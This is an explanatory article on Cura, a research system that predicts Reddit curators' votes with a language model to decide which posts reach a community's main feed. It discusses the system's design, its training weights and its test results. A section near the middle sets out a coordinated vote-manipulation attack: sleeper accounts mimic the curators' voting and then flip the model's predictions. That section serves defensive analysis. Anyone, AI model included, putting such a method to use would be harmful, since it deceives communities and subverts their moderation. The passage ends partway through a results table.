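# Cura: curating social media feeds by predicting community members' votes

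## What is Cura, and how would a community use it?

Cura is a research system that helps an online community choose which posts all its members see. The community names some members as curators. A machine-learning model then predicts which curators would vote for each new post, and posts with enough predicted votes enter the main feed. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) presents the system as a way to keep editorial control when a community has too many posts for any editor to read. Wanrong He built it during an internship at Stanford University with Mitchell Gordon, Lindsay Popowski and Michael Bernstein. They tested it on voting records from the discussion site Reddit and did not deploy it in a live community.

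Choosing posts by hand works when there are few submissions. The administrators of Slashdot, a technology news site, pick a small number of submitted stories each day. The *New York Times* highlights some reader comments as "NYT Picks", and even that takes a dedicated, paid team. A large subreddit (a topic community on Reddit) can receive hundreds or thousands of posts a day, and volunteers run it. Reddit reported that moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, 68.6% of them through automated tools.

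Most platforms therefore publish every post at once and let members' votes rank it afterwards. He and colleagues call this design broadcast, and compare it to giving everyone in an audience a microphone. Posting is easy, but off-topic and aggressive posts attract attention, and newcomers copy what they see. The ranking also mostly reflects the tastes of a small group of active voters whom nobody appointed. In the sample of Reddit votes that He and colleagues used, the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. The sample covers only people who had made their votes public, so the figure for all of Reddit may differ.

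Reddit's trending feed, r/popular, also favours activity. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) tracked it for 11 months in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* and found that recent comments helped posts to climb the feed and stay there. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, conceded in the company's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that r/popular shows what the most active users like, and the company is moving towards personal feeds. In October 2026, it began splitting the home feed into a For You tab, with recommendations, and a Following tab, with only the communities the reader has joined, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*. Both tabs serve the individual reader, and neither gives a community's leaders a say over ranking. The preprint of the r/popular audit, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), points out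 that community leaders largely lack such a say.

Curation, as He and colleagues use the word, means choosing which submitted posts a whole community sees. Moderation mostly means removing posts that break a rule, so a dull post that breaks none stays up. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Reddit's new Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a written rule, and moderators decide whether the tool flags or deletes such posts. Personalisation selects posts for each reader, so two members of the same community may see quite different ones. A platform could combine it with curation by letting curators choose a shared set of posts and then ordering that set for each reader.

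### The path of a post

An administrator sets up Cura by picking curators from among the members, using a screen that lists each candidate's communities and past votes. The administrator also sets two thresholds. The curation threshold is the share of curators who must support a post, through a real or predicted upvote, before it enters the main feed. He et al. recommend 50%. The confidence threshold is the probability above which the model counts a curator as upvoting a post. It starts at 0.5, and the researchers expect only expert users to change it, for instance to require 90% certainty before counting a predicted upvote.

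Members post and vote as before. When a new post arrives, Cura's model, a neural network trained on past votes, estimates how likely each curator is to upvote it. Cura counts the curators whose probability clears the confidence threshold and adds any who have actually upvoted the post. If the total passes the curation threshold, the post goes to the frontstage, the feed that members see by default. Otherwise it waits backstage, a less visible area open to all members or, if the administrator prefers, only to trusted ones. Each vote by an ordinary member, called a peer vote, is evidence of how the curators would vote, so Cura updates its estimates whenever one comes in. A post can therefore move to the frontstage hours after it was submitted, or return backstage.

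In a community with seven curators and both thresholds at their usual settings, a post needs four curators, because three of seven is 43% and four is 57%. The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, only curator F's entry changes when F votes, although in Cura that vote would also shift the other estimates slightly.

| Curator | On submission | After F votes | After several peer votes |
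|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84, upvote | 0.84, upvote | 0.86, upvote |
| B | 0.71, upvote | 0.71, upvote | 0.74, upvote |
| C | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56, upvote |
| D | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.20 | real upvote | real upvote |
| G | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Support | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Place | backstage | backstage | frontstage |

The model predicted only a one-in-five chance that F would like the post. F upvotes it backstage anyway, and the real vote replaces the prediction, but the post is still one supporter short. Then some members whose votes have tended to agree with C's upvote the post, C's probability passes 0.5, and the post moves to the frontstage. If A now reads it and downvotes it, support falls to three and the post returns backstage. If the administrator had set the confidence threshold at 0.8, neither B nor C would ever have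 counted as supporters, and the post would have stayed backstage.

Counting predicted upvotes this way discards much of the information in the model's estimates. If seven curators each have a 0.45 probability of upvoting a post, the count is zero, although about three of them would upvote it if the probabilities are right. Raising all seven probabilities to 0.55 brings the count to seven, but the expected number of real upvotes rises only to about four. A small shift in the estimates can therefore move a post from no predicted upvotes to the top of the feed. Curators can still cast their own votes, which is the safeguard against a bad shift.

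Cura would also need some members to read the backstage, just as Reddit relies on a few users who browse its "new" listing and find what everyone else sees later. He et al. liken submitting a post to submitting a paper to a conference, where some work never gets in. They expect members to keep voting because their votes still affect the outcome. That is plausible, but only a test in a live community could confirm it.

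In the paper's example, a fictional founder named Alice starts a community for technology news because she cares about security and regulation. It grows to cover all technology news, then drifts towards cryptocurrency, and Alice and the early members leave. Her second community uses Cura, with herself and some active members of the old one as curators. Newcomers find stories about freshly discovered security flaws at the top of the feed. When someone floods the community with thinly disguised cryptocurrency scams, Cura keeps those posts backstage. It still moves forward a story about the US securities regulator considering rules for cryptocurrency, which a ban on the word "cryptocurrency" would have blocked along with the scams.

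Alice's community is hypothetical. Cura offers an alternative view of Reddit's feeds, using Reddit data but with no connection to the site's own controls, and it doesn't check that the person naming the curators runs the subreddit. To adopt it, a real subreddit would have to change how its votes work behind the scenes or install a bot to do so. Cura's creators suspect that a new platform, with every community curated from the start, would be easier to build and easier for members to understand. A site that keeps all posts visible could rank them by the share of curators who support them, instead of using that share to decide which posts appear. The code repository, *Curation Modeling*, provides the data and a trained model for other researchers.

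### Whose votes count

The choice of curators largely decides what kind of community results. Alice's handful of like-minded people work as an editorial group, which suits a community with a narrow purpose and strong taste. In one demonstration on the subreddit r/teenagers, curators drawn from r/Feminism and curators drawn from r/MensRights produced clearly different feeds from the same submissions.

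A community can also set up a stakeholder roundtable, with curators from each interested group, to give minorities a say they would not have under majority voting. But a seat alone does not guarantee much influence, because Cura gives each curator one equal vote. A minority with two of seven seats still needs two allies to get a post into the feed at a 50% threshold. At 25%, it could do so unaided, but so could any other two curators. An administrator who wants a real roundtable therefore has to consider the threshold and the seats together. The paper mentions unequal weights, such as a chief editor whose vote counts for more, as a future addition.

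Democratic curation makes every member with at least five votes in the community a curator. It differs from broadcast because the model predicts the votes that people did not cast. Someone who reads daily and has voted six times therefore counts as much as someone who has voted six thousand times. Ordinary ranking leaves out these quiet readers, or lurkers. The five-vote minimum gives the model some behaviour to learn from, but it excludes members who only read.

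Choosing curators involves further trade-offs, according to He and colleagues. Expert curators may raise the quality of posts but make the choice less democratic, and a panel with widely differing opinions guards against narrowness but may leave the community without a clear purpose. They see little need for Cura in a close-knit group of fewer than 50 people who trust one another, where the model would also have few votes to learn from. They recommend it for communities of 50 or more, and strongly recommend it for those above 500 that want a curated feel.

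### Objections to the design

Curation gives a few people control over what thousands read, and He and colleagues acknowledge that people have historically used centralised power to suppress unwelcome views. They respond in part that every community already follows somebody's taste, and that the platform's design and the habits of heavy voters currently determine whose. They think it is better to make that choice openly, where members can argue about it. They add that a community could elect its curators, a remedy they take from Jo Freeman's feminist essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness".

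The argument for openness is good, because members can object to a list of names far more easily than to a pattern of activity. Elections are a weaker answer, mainly because Cura doesn't have any. An administrator picks the curators, sets both thresholds and can change them at will. If the people who vote for curators are the same tenth who cast most of the upvotes, an election may reproduce broadcast. Cura also doesn't limit how many communities one person may curate. heise online's *More personalization* reports that Reddit announced a limit in December 2025 on how many heavily visited subreddits one user may moderate.

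A member who is made a curator because of an unusual perspective can become a target for people who dislike the resulting feed. He and colleagues would warn candidates and ask for their consent, keep individual votes open to audit but not necessarily public, and appoint several curators in contentious groups so that nobody serves alone. These precautions are easy and sensible, but private votes are a problem for elections, since members cannot judge a curator whose record they cannot see. Curators also have to consent to the model voting in their name, because a wrong prediction could get them harassed over a post they would have voted down. Under democratic curation, where everyone past the fifth vote becomes a curator, this means asking every active member for consent.

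The mechanism also doesn't favour decent content. A group that enjoys bigotry can appoint bigots as curators, and the model will find more of what they like. He and colleagues propose that the platform keep a hidden test set of objectionable material and run the model on it for each proposed curator. If the model predicts upvotes for this material, the platform could refuse the curator or stop the model from approving such posts. The platform would later run automated audits to find communities whose models let hateful content through, and could quarantine or expel them.

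Examining a model has one advantage over supervising human editors, because a platform can do it before the community has published anything. It protects nobody on a site whose owners share the group's views. It also depends on the test set, which can become outdated as slang changes. Cura's model processes only text, so a hateful picture under an innocent title would pass. Refusing people a seat because of upvotes they never gave penalises them for a prediction, so they should have at least some right of appeal.

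The last worry is that a community could become an echo chamber, where members hear only their own opinions and grow more fixed in them. He and colleagues imagine a beauty community that comes to encourage extreme dieting. They suggest showing members how broad a range of views their community covers, mixing the curators, and linking communities in a hierarchy so that posts travel between them. Popowski and Bernstein later worked on *Burst* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a design close to this last idea. People post first to small trusted groups, whose members can then pass the post on to other groups.

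A panel with mixed views can still produce a one-sided feed. If seven curators split four to three, the four can approve any post they agree on, while the three need at least one more vote. Links between communities bring in outside posts, but the receiving community's curators would still decide which ones reach the frontstage. A wider supply of posts also may not widen what people see. Green, Mccabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curation Bubbles* that partisans can share and consume content with a consistent slant even when it comes from a variety of sources.

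He and colleagues also argue that not every community should want outside views. In a group for people recovering from eating disorders, opposing opinions would do direct harm, and fashion posts from a neighbouring community might too. They are right about that group, but it means the remedies have to stay optional, so the beauty community that most needs them can decline to use them.

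## How does Cura predict a vote, and what does it owe to jury learning?

Cura's model grew out of jury learning, a method that Mitchell Gordon and Michael Bernstein had published with other colleagues a year earlier. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted to let the people who build a classifier choose whose judgement it imitates, and they used toxic comment detection as their example. Cura keeps the central idea of making a separate prediction for each person and applies it to votes on posts.

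### Jury learning

A company that wants to train a toxicity classifier usually pays several annotators to label each comment, then keeps only the majority label. If three of five annotators call a comment harmless and the two who disagree belong to the group it insults, the training data show only the harmless label. Even with all five labels, a model that gives one answer per comment makes the fewest errors by matching the largest group.

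In the dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time over whether a comment was toxic at all. Some of this is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that people answer inconsistently about 25% of the time. But it also reports stable differences associated with personality, moral values and, for some tasks, group identity. Earlier work by Gordon's group suggests that the usual scores overstate how well classifiers perform when annotators disagree. A toxicity classifier that scored 0.95, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1, dropped to 0.73 when the evaluation properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

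Jury learning predicts each annotator's rating separately, because a moderator needs to know which annotators would call a comment toxic, not just that 60% of them would. A film service similarly predicts how each subscriber would rate a film, but it can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of that film. A new comment has no ratings yet, so the model has to predict them from the comment's text.

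Gordon and colleagues combined two kinds of model to do this. BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, converts the comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Other embeddings represent the annotator and the annotator's groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation. A recommender network called a Deep & Cross Network uses all of these to predict a rating from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Some of its layers model explicit combinations of features, such as a particular annotator with a particular kind of comment, and others model less obvious patterns. The group embeddings help because most annotators had rated only 20 comments, too few to reveal much about one person. The annotator embedding captures how each annotator differs from their groups.

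To get a verdict, the practitioner describes the 12 seats of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators from the dataset who match the description, then averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages. In the tests, a median of 1 or more counted as toxic. Mistaken predictions about a few annotators barely change the median, but an error that affected most of them would shift it. The split among the juries also shows how firm the verdict is, since a verdict shared by 85 of the 100 juries is firmer than one shared by 51.

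The system can also search for the smallest change to the seats that would reverse a verdict, which shows a practitioner when the verdict depends on the choice of jurors. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 1.8 on average and members of another 0.7. A jury with three seats for the first group and nine for the second averages 0.98, just below the threshold for toxic. Moving one seat from the second group to the first raises the average to 1.07, which reverses the verdict.

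Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments held out of training. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier built on BERTweet. A version that had the annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier was worst. Jury learning reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

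The researchers then recruited 18 moderators, mostly from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for a hypothetical social network. They analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out two whose designers had misread the "Other" option. Non-White people had 2.9 times the representation on these juries that they had in the dataset. On average, a jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, disproportionately on comments that annotators disagreed about. This is good evidence that the choice of jurors matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. The comparison changed the model as well as the jurors, so some of the reversals may come from better predictions. Also, a reversal is an improvement only if one accepts the moderator's choice of jury.

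### From demographic seats to named curators

Practitioners using jury learning typically specify the kinds of people they want on a jury, whereas a Cura administrator names actual community members. Cura's model is given no information about these members' race, gender or politics beyond what can be inferred from their votes. Later research supports this choice. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual annotators' labels in five datasets, giving it either each person's age, gender, race and education or just an identification number. The model predicted much better with the number, and adding the demographic details made no substantial difference. Those details alone helped mainly when a person's combination of them was unique and therefore identified that person. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite one earlier study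 in which demographics worked better than identity.

They also found that neither kind of information helped with people absent from the training data. Cura likewise can only make predictions for users whose votes it has trained on, so a curator needs some voting history first.

Because Cura uses named curators, it also doesn't resample 100 juries as jury learning does. If the model is wrong about one annotator in jury learning, that person sits on only some of the juries, and taking the median across juries limits the effect of the error. In a panel of seven curators, the same error adds a wrong vote to every count and can decide whether a post reaches the main feed. Curators can correct the error by voting themselves, whereas the annotators in jury learning don't rate new comments.

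Cura trains on votes that members cast anyway, so a community doesn't have to pay for labels. But votes are harder to interpret than labels, because Reddit users choose what to vote on and why, whereas annotators answer a set question about every comment on a list. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit over a year. The volunteers rated 73% of the posts they voted on without first opening the content or the comments. Cura uses an upvote as a proxy for what a user wants to see in the community, but many upvotes may be closer to a judgment of the headline.

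Cura's most useful addition to jury learning is the peer vote. Jury learning relies only on a comment's text, but other members' votes can give Cura evidence that the text may not contain, such as whether a joke is funny.

### The model and its training data

Cura's curation model is simpler than the one in jury learning and has no separate recommender network. The software writes everything about a possible vote into one string of text, with a marker before each item to identify it. For a news story about melting glaciers, the string might contain the following:

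| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| User whose vote the model predicts | a token that stands for this user alone |
| Author of the post | the author's own token |
| Community | News |
| Time of the vote | 6 November 2023 |
| Flagged as unsuitable for work | false |
| Website the post links to | a newspaper's domain |
| Text of the post | "Glaciers in Europe are melting at a record rate" |

The string goes into BERT-mini, a small version of the widely used language model BERT. BERT-mini was already trained on ordinary text, but the user tokens are new, so each starts with a random embedding that training adjusts to help predict the user's votes. The model processes the string to produce a representation of the user's token in the context of this post and this community. A final linear layer converts that representation into *p*, the probability that the user would upvote the post.

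Each user adds only one token, so a single model can serve thousands of people. Xu and Jurgens describe this as the main advantage of embeddings over older designs that gave each annotator a separate output layer, which work poorly when most people have supplied few labels. Including the community's name lets the model predict different votes from the same person in r/Jokes and r/science, and including the post's author lets it account for a user's tendency to upvote or downvote particular people.

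He and colleagues trained and tested Cura on 1,966,122 votes that Reddit users had made public, 4.4% of a larger collection. The votes were on 518,798 posts, just under four per post, in 18 subreddits about politics, jokes, science, identity and teenage life. They used a random 80% of the votes for training and the rest for testing. Some of the votes are the initial upvotes that users gave their own posts, which are presumably weak evidence of their taste.

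Besides being dominated by the most active users, the data are 74% upvotes. Over half of the votes, 1,082,006, come from r/politics, while only 137 come from r/ScienceFacts. A model trained on such data could do quite well by always predicting an upvote, or by fitting the votes of a few thousand heavy users of r/politics.

Other researchers would now struggle to build a similar dataset. The setting that makes votes public appears on the older version of Reddit, and He and colleagues fetched the posts' text through Reddit's programming interface. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, quotes Reddit administrators who plan to restrict the old site to people who have used it in the past six months, and to end public access to the programming interface in March 2027.

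### Weighting the votes

To correct the imbalances, He and colleagues make some votes count for more than others during training. The model's error on each vote is its cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows steeply as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. They multiply this penalty by a weight:

weight = (1 ÷ the user's votes in that direction) × (all votes on the post ÷ votes on the post in that direction) × (1.5 for a downvote, 1 for an upvote)

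A post might have eight upvotes and two downvotes. One downvote comes from a user who has cast 40 downvotes in total, and one upvote comes from a user who has cast 200 upvotes.

| Factor | The downvote | The upvote |
|---|---|---|
| User's votes in that direction | 1/40 | 1/200 |
| Votes on the post | 10/2 | 10/8 |
| Direction | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.1875 | 0.00625 |

The downvote weighs 30 times as much as the upvote. If the model gets both votes wrong, giving each actual vote only a 10% chance, the unweighted penalty is 2.3 for each. After weighting, the penalty is 0.43 for the downvote and 0.014 for the upvote, so training does far more to correct the mistake on the downvote.

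The user factor limits the influence of heavy voters. Two hundred upvotes at 1/200 each add up to one, as do five upvotes at 1/5 each, so every user's upvotes carry the same total weight before the other factors apply. Downvotes are weighted the same way, so a user's rare downvotes count as much in total as their many upvotes. The post factor gives the upvotes and downvotes on a post equal total weight. On this post, the eight upvotes get 1.25 each and the two downvotes get 5 each, so each side totals 10. Without the post factor, the model could score well by learning which posts are popular and predicting that everyone likes them, which is the majority rule that jury learning was designed to avoid. He and colleagues added the factor of 1.5 because the model still tended strongly to predict upvotes.

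Weighting has a drawback for users with short records. If someone has downvoted once, that vote gets a user factor of 1, which is 40 times the factor for a vote by the user in the example. Training will then put heavy weight on fitting that vote, even if the user cast it by accident.

### How a new vote changes the predictions

The introduction to *Cura* lists members' upvotes among the model's inputs, but the text string given to the model contains no upvotes. Other members' votes affect the predictions only by changing the model itself.

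In the initial training, every vote is a separate example. If X, Y and a curator upvoted a post and Z downvoted it, the model processes four strings that differ mainly in the user's token and the time. Over many such posts, training tends to give similar embeddings to people who vote alike. If X and the curator usually agree, their tokens come to have similar effects on *p*, even though the training data has no label for their agreement.

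Cura uses this overlap when a new vote comes in. Suppose X upvotes a post waiting backstage. The system writes the string for X and this post, compares the model's prediction with the upvote, and takes one small training step that raises *p* for X. This step fine-tunes the whole model, including the parts that process the post's text, author and community. The system then runs the model again for every curator. If a curator's token has much the same effect as X's, their *p* for the post should clearly rise. If a curator usually disagrees with X, their *p* should change little or possibly fall. The training step makes only a small correction when the model had already predicted X's upvote, because the error is small.

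He and colleagues report that a step takes less than a second and suggest freezing parts of the model if a community needs more speed. They also see an advantage in recent votes having more influence than old ones, because people's opinions change.

The model doesn't store who voted on a post, so there is no simple way to undo a vote that a member withdraws. The order in which votes arrive can also affect the result. All the communities share one model, and each update changes it, so an upvote on a joke can slightly alter the predictions for a political story. These effects may be negligible if the updates are small, but they make it hard to explain to a member why their post moved.

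Newer language models offer another way to predict a curator's vote. Predicting how a particular annotator would label a text is now a standard exercise, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) set it as one of two tasks in a research competition. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models could do this effectively from examples in the prompt. A system like Cura could put a curator's past votes in the prompt, along with the peer votes on the new post. It would need no training step, and if someone withdrew a vote, it could leave that vote out of the prompt. Whether this would match Cura's accuracy on Reddit votes is an open question.

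### What the probability means

Cura trains only on votes that people cast, and the data don't record when a user scrolls past a post. So *p* estimates how likely a user is to upvote a post if they vote on it, but not how likely they are to vote. This means *p* can be much higher than the chance of an upvote, because many users rarely vote. About half of the users whom Glenski and colleagues followed voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site. If a curator votes on one post in a hundred and *p* is 0.9, the chance that they would upvote the post is about 0.9%.

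Cura is right to predict the direction of a vote rather than whether a curator would vote, because it is meant to supply the votes that curators have no time to cast. A model of whether they would vote would again favour the most active people. But people don't choose at random which posts to vote on. They vote on posts that pleased or annoyed them, and the model has to extrapolate from those to the many posts they would have been indifferent to. It has no output for indifference, so a curator who wouldn't have cared about a post still gets a *p* on one side of the confidence threshold or the other, and Cura counts the result as support or the lack of it.

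The weights further complicate the meaning of *p*. Ignoring the post factor, if a user has cast 200 upvotes and 40 downvotes, each downvote weighs 7.5 times as much as each upvote. A model that minimised the weighted error perfectly would then give a *p* of 0.5 only to a post that the user had an 88% chance of upvoting. A post with this user's usual chance of an upvote, 83%, would get 0.4. For any user who has voted in both directions, a post with that user's usual chance of an upvote would also get 0.4, and *p* would pass 0.5 once the odds of an upvote exceeded 1.5 times the user's usual odds.

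A real network will only approximate this, and every fine-tuning step shifts it a little. At the default threshold, a predicted upvote means roughly that the post suits the curator better than the posts they usually vote on. That is probably a better test for a feed than a plain probability above 0.5, which would let most posts through because three-quarters of all votes are upvotes. A confidence threshold of 0.9 is also stricter than an administrator might assume. For the user with 200 upvotes and 40 downvotes, a post would need a real upvote probability of about 98.5%.

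## How well did Cura work when it was tested?

All the tests of Cura used old Reddit votes. The researchers hid some votes from the model and checked whether it could predict them, then compared the feeds that different groups of curators would have produced. The model predicted frequent voters' votes well, and changing the curators changed the feeds, but no community actually used the feeds.

### Predicting individual votes

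The main test used 103,818 upvotes and the same number of downvotes, so guessing would score 50%. Cura's model got 81.96% right and did equally well on upvotes and downvotes. A version trained to predict only the majority vote on each post scored 65.96%. The 16-point gap is the best evidence that Cura's model learns individual tastes. The model's accuracy stayed above 70% whether a user had voted with the majority on a post or against it.

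Real votes, however, are 74% upvotes. If the model kept the same error rates on that mix, about 7% of its predicted upvotes would be wrong, compared with nearly 40% of its predicted downvotes. The backstage could therefore contain many posts that the curators would have liked.

The headline accuracy figure also mostly reflects heavy voters, because they cast most of the votes in the data. The model was right over 80% of the time for users with more than 50 votes, but only 73% for users with ten votes in the training data and 62% for those with one. Democratic curation is meant to include quiet members and admits anyone with five votes, so the model's accuracy for many of its curators would be between 62% and 73%.

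Cura's accuracy also varied between communities. It averaged 77.86% across the 18 subreddits. The overall figure is higher mainly because r/politics, where accuracy was 84.49%, dominates the data. Accuracy was highest in r/Conservative, at 91.51%. It was 69.35% in r/trans and 50%, no better than guessing, in r/ScienceFacts, which had too few votes for the model to learn from.

Based on these results, He and colleagues suggest at least 2,000 training votes per community. That is hard to reconcile with their advice to use Cura in communities of 50 or more. Fifty members would have to cast an average of 40 votes each. If voting were as uneven as in the Reddit sample, five of them would cast about 1,720 of the 2,000 votes and the other 45 about six each. Even 2,000 votes may not be enough, since r/trans had slightly more than that in training. The small subreddits in the test also shared a model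 trained on more than 1.5 million votes from elsewhere, which a new platform made up of small communities would not have at first.

### Posts the model has not seen

For the main test, the researchers randomly split individual votes rather than whole posts. If four people had voted on a post, the model had typically trained on two or three of those votes before predicting another. The test still has value because Cura is meant to learn from other people's votes, but 81.96% is not the accuracy to expect when a post has just arrived.

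A second test kept every vote on the test posts out of the training data. The model predicted 73.03% of those votes correctly from the post alone. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the post's other votes one at a time, with one step per vote, and its accuracy rose to 82.19% after ten votes and 92.02% after 20. This large gain supports the central idea of the design.

The starting figure of 73% is harder to judge, because He and colleagues don't say whether this test had equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. If it did, 73% is far better than chance. If it had the natural mix of votes, a model that always predicted an upvote would have scored about 74%. They argue that the later gain doesn't come from copying the majority, since the model keeps its own prediction when it expects a user to disagree with the crowd. It would still help to know how well the majority vote of the same 20 peers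 would have predicted the user's vote.

Posts in the data average just under four votes, and few have the 21 or more needed to contribute to the 92% figure. Unless the researchers followed the same posts throughout, part of the rise may come from comparing popular posts with ordinary ones. A live platform would have more votes to work with because it would have access to private votes as well as public ones. But the posts that most need peer votes are backstage, where fewer people see them.

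### Could voters manipulate it?

He and colleagues say that a small number of people upvoting toxic posts would not change the model's predictions. Cura should learn that these people's votes are unrelated to the curators' opinions, so their influence should fade. This is plausible for ordinary trolls, but the experiment the researchers cite in support also shows how a more patient attack could work.

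In that experiment, the researchers picked a user whose vote the model would predict and found the 50 people whose past votes most resembled that user's. They then invented votes for these people on the same post. When the invented votes agreed with the user's real vote, the model became accurate faster than it had with ordinary peers. When they all disagreed with it, the model's confidence fell, it eventually reversed its prediction, and its accuracy dropped almost to zero. It took more votes to mislead the model than to help it.

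The researchers describe this reversal as desired, and it makes sense for a model that predicts curators' votes. If everyone who normally agrees with a curator dislikes a post, the curator probably will too. But the model cannot tell a sincere change of opinion from a coordinated one. To exploit this, an attacker would need accounts that have voted like the curators in the past. A crowd of new accounts would be of little use.

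Building such accounts would take time but not much skill. An attacker could upvote whatever appears on the frontstage for a few weeks, then have all the accounts upvote one bad post backstage. An account that votes honestly a hundred times and dishonestly once would still have a voting record much like the curators'. The attacker also wouldn't need to change the prediction for every curator. If three of seven are already predicted to upvote the post, changing the prediction for one more is enough. Curators could vote the post down once they saw it, but by then it would be in the main feed.

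Research on Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, gives some idea of how serious this could be. Volunteers rate short notes that add context to posts, and the algorithm selects notes that people of different political leanings find helpful. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. They found that bad raters could completely degrade it even at 5–20% of the total, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Coordinated raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted and leave most others alone, which would make the attack hard to notice.

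Giving more weight to raters with good records partly protects against manipulation. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) weighted each rater by how closely their past ratings followed the estimated quality of notes, after allowing for ideology. The method was very good at identifying crude attackers, such as people who rated at random. Against coordinated groups of raters with established records, it reduced the mean squared shift in the targeted notes' scores by between 8% and 39%. Goyal and colleagues concede that someone could rate honestly to build up influence and then use it on a few targets. Cura uses a different algorithm, so these numbers don't apply to it, but it also uses past votes to learn whose votes to rely on.

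A varied panel of curators would probably be the best protection against partisan voting. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a version of Cura to defend Burst, their later design in which members' votes pass posts from group to group. If three partisans with the same opinions upvoted a post, the model would raise its predictions mainly for people like them, and the post would still lack predicted support from everyone else. Nobody has tested this defence, but it should work when the curators differ. If they all think alike, accounts that imitate one of them will also imitate the rest, so the like-minded editorial groups that Cura makes easiest to set up may also be the easiest to fool.

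He and his colleagues think a more serious attack would be for someone to pose as a respected member until an administrator makes them a curator. That person could then cast real votes, and no improvement to the predictions would stop them.

### Do different curators produce different feeds?

To compare the preferences of different political communities, the researchers mixed 500 posts from each of six political subreddits. Each subreddit's curators were users who had voted there at least five times and upvoted at least 70% of the time. The researchers used the model's predictions to calculate the share of each group that would upvote each post, then measured how closely these shares correlated between groups. A correlation of 1 means that two groups' preferences rise and fall together, and a negative correlation means that posts popular with one group tend to be unpopular with the other.

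| Groups of curators | Correlation |
|---|---|
| r/Conservative and r/Republican | 0.837 |
| r/Liberal and r/democrats | 0.957 |
| r/Conservative and r/Liberal | -0.342 |
| Random users and r/Liberal | 0.878 |
| Random users and r/Conservative | 0.004 |

The pattern is reassuring because it fits what one would expect from American politics. The last two rows show that a panel drawn at random from this mixed community would choose much the same posts as a liberal one, so a random panel is not necessarily balanced. The size of the contrast is less certain. The researchers chose the curators for upvoting in particular subreddits, and the model normally receives the name of a post's subreddit, so it may have separated the groups partly by that name.

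The differences were much smaller in r/teenagers. Correlations between curators who were also active in r/Feminism, r/MensRights, r/LesbianActually or r/gay ranged from 0.614 to 0.837, so these groups agreed about many of the posts. The sample feeds in the paper look more distinct because the researchers selected posts that one group liked much more than the others did. In r/technology, the researchers grouped users by voting pattern. The groups included users who preferred security and regulation, and others who preferred posts written by Reddit users to links from the press.

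To test whether people would notice such differences, the researchers recruited 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 15 pairs of feeds. Both feeds in a pair came from the same 500 posts, and the worker had to pick the one that a named group had upvoted. The other feed used either Reddit's ordinary scores or a different group of curators. The workers chose correctly 254 times out of 300 (84.7%).

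The statistics reported for this result are flawed. The paper gives a z-score of 9.486, but 254 correct answers out of 300 give about 12.0. The test also treats the 300 answers as independent, but each worker gave 15 of them and all the workers saw the same pairs, so a perceptive worker or an easy pair would affect many answers.

The conclusion holds despite both problems. The 20 workers gave 254 correct answers in total, and each could give at most 15, so at least 15 workers must have got more than half of their pairs right. If everyone had been guessing, that would happen only about 2% of the time. Most workers must also have been right about at least 11 of the 15 pairs, so a few easy pairs can't explain the result.

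Some pairs were very easy to tell apart, though. Every worker could distinguish the version of r/worldnews curated by r/india members from the one curated by r/france members, and they pointed out that the first kept mentioning India. They found it much harder to tell ordinary r/worldnews from a version curated by r/Liberal members, probably because Reddit already leans liberal. The workers were also outsiders, who could succeed by matching posts to a stereotype of the group. Only the curators could say whether a feed reflected what they wanted.

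The researchers also compared the ranking of r/teenagers posts by Reddit's actual scores with their ranking under democratic curation. The correlation was 0.664, and the researchers conclude that including quieter members might change the order of posts substantially. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including them. One ranking comes from real votes and the other from predictions, so the model's mistakes would make the rankings differ even if both counted the same people. The democratic ranking correlated more strongly with those of the small curator groups, at 0.812 to 0.919, but these rankings all came from the same model and share its mistakes.

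### Did curation reduce bad posts?

The paper's abstract says curation can reduce antisocial behaviour by half. The evidence comes from 1,500 random posts in r/teenagers. Crowd workers, assisted by an AI system, checked the posts for eight kinds of violation, including bigotry, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. A post counted as a violation if two of three workers agreed it broke at least one norm. The researchers then calculated the violation rate among the posts each set of curators would have let through.

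The paper gives only the rates and their confidence intervals, but the number of posts in each feed can be estimated from the width of the intervals. The other counts in this table are calculated from those estimates.

| | Broadcast | Democratic curation | r/LesbianActually curators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 5.60% | 3.51% | 2.48% |
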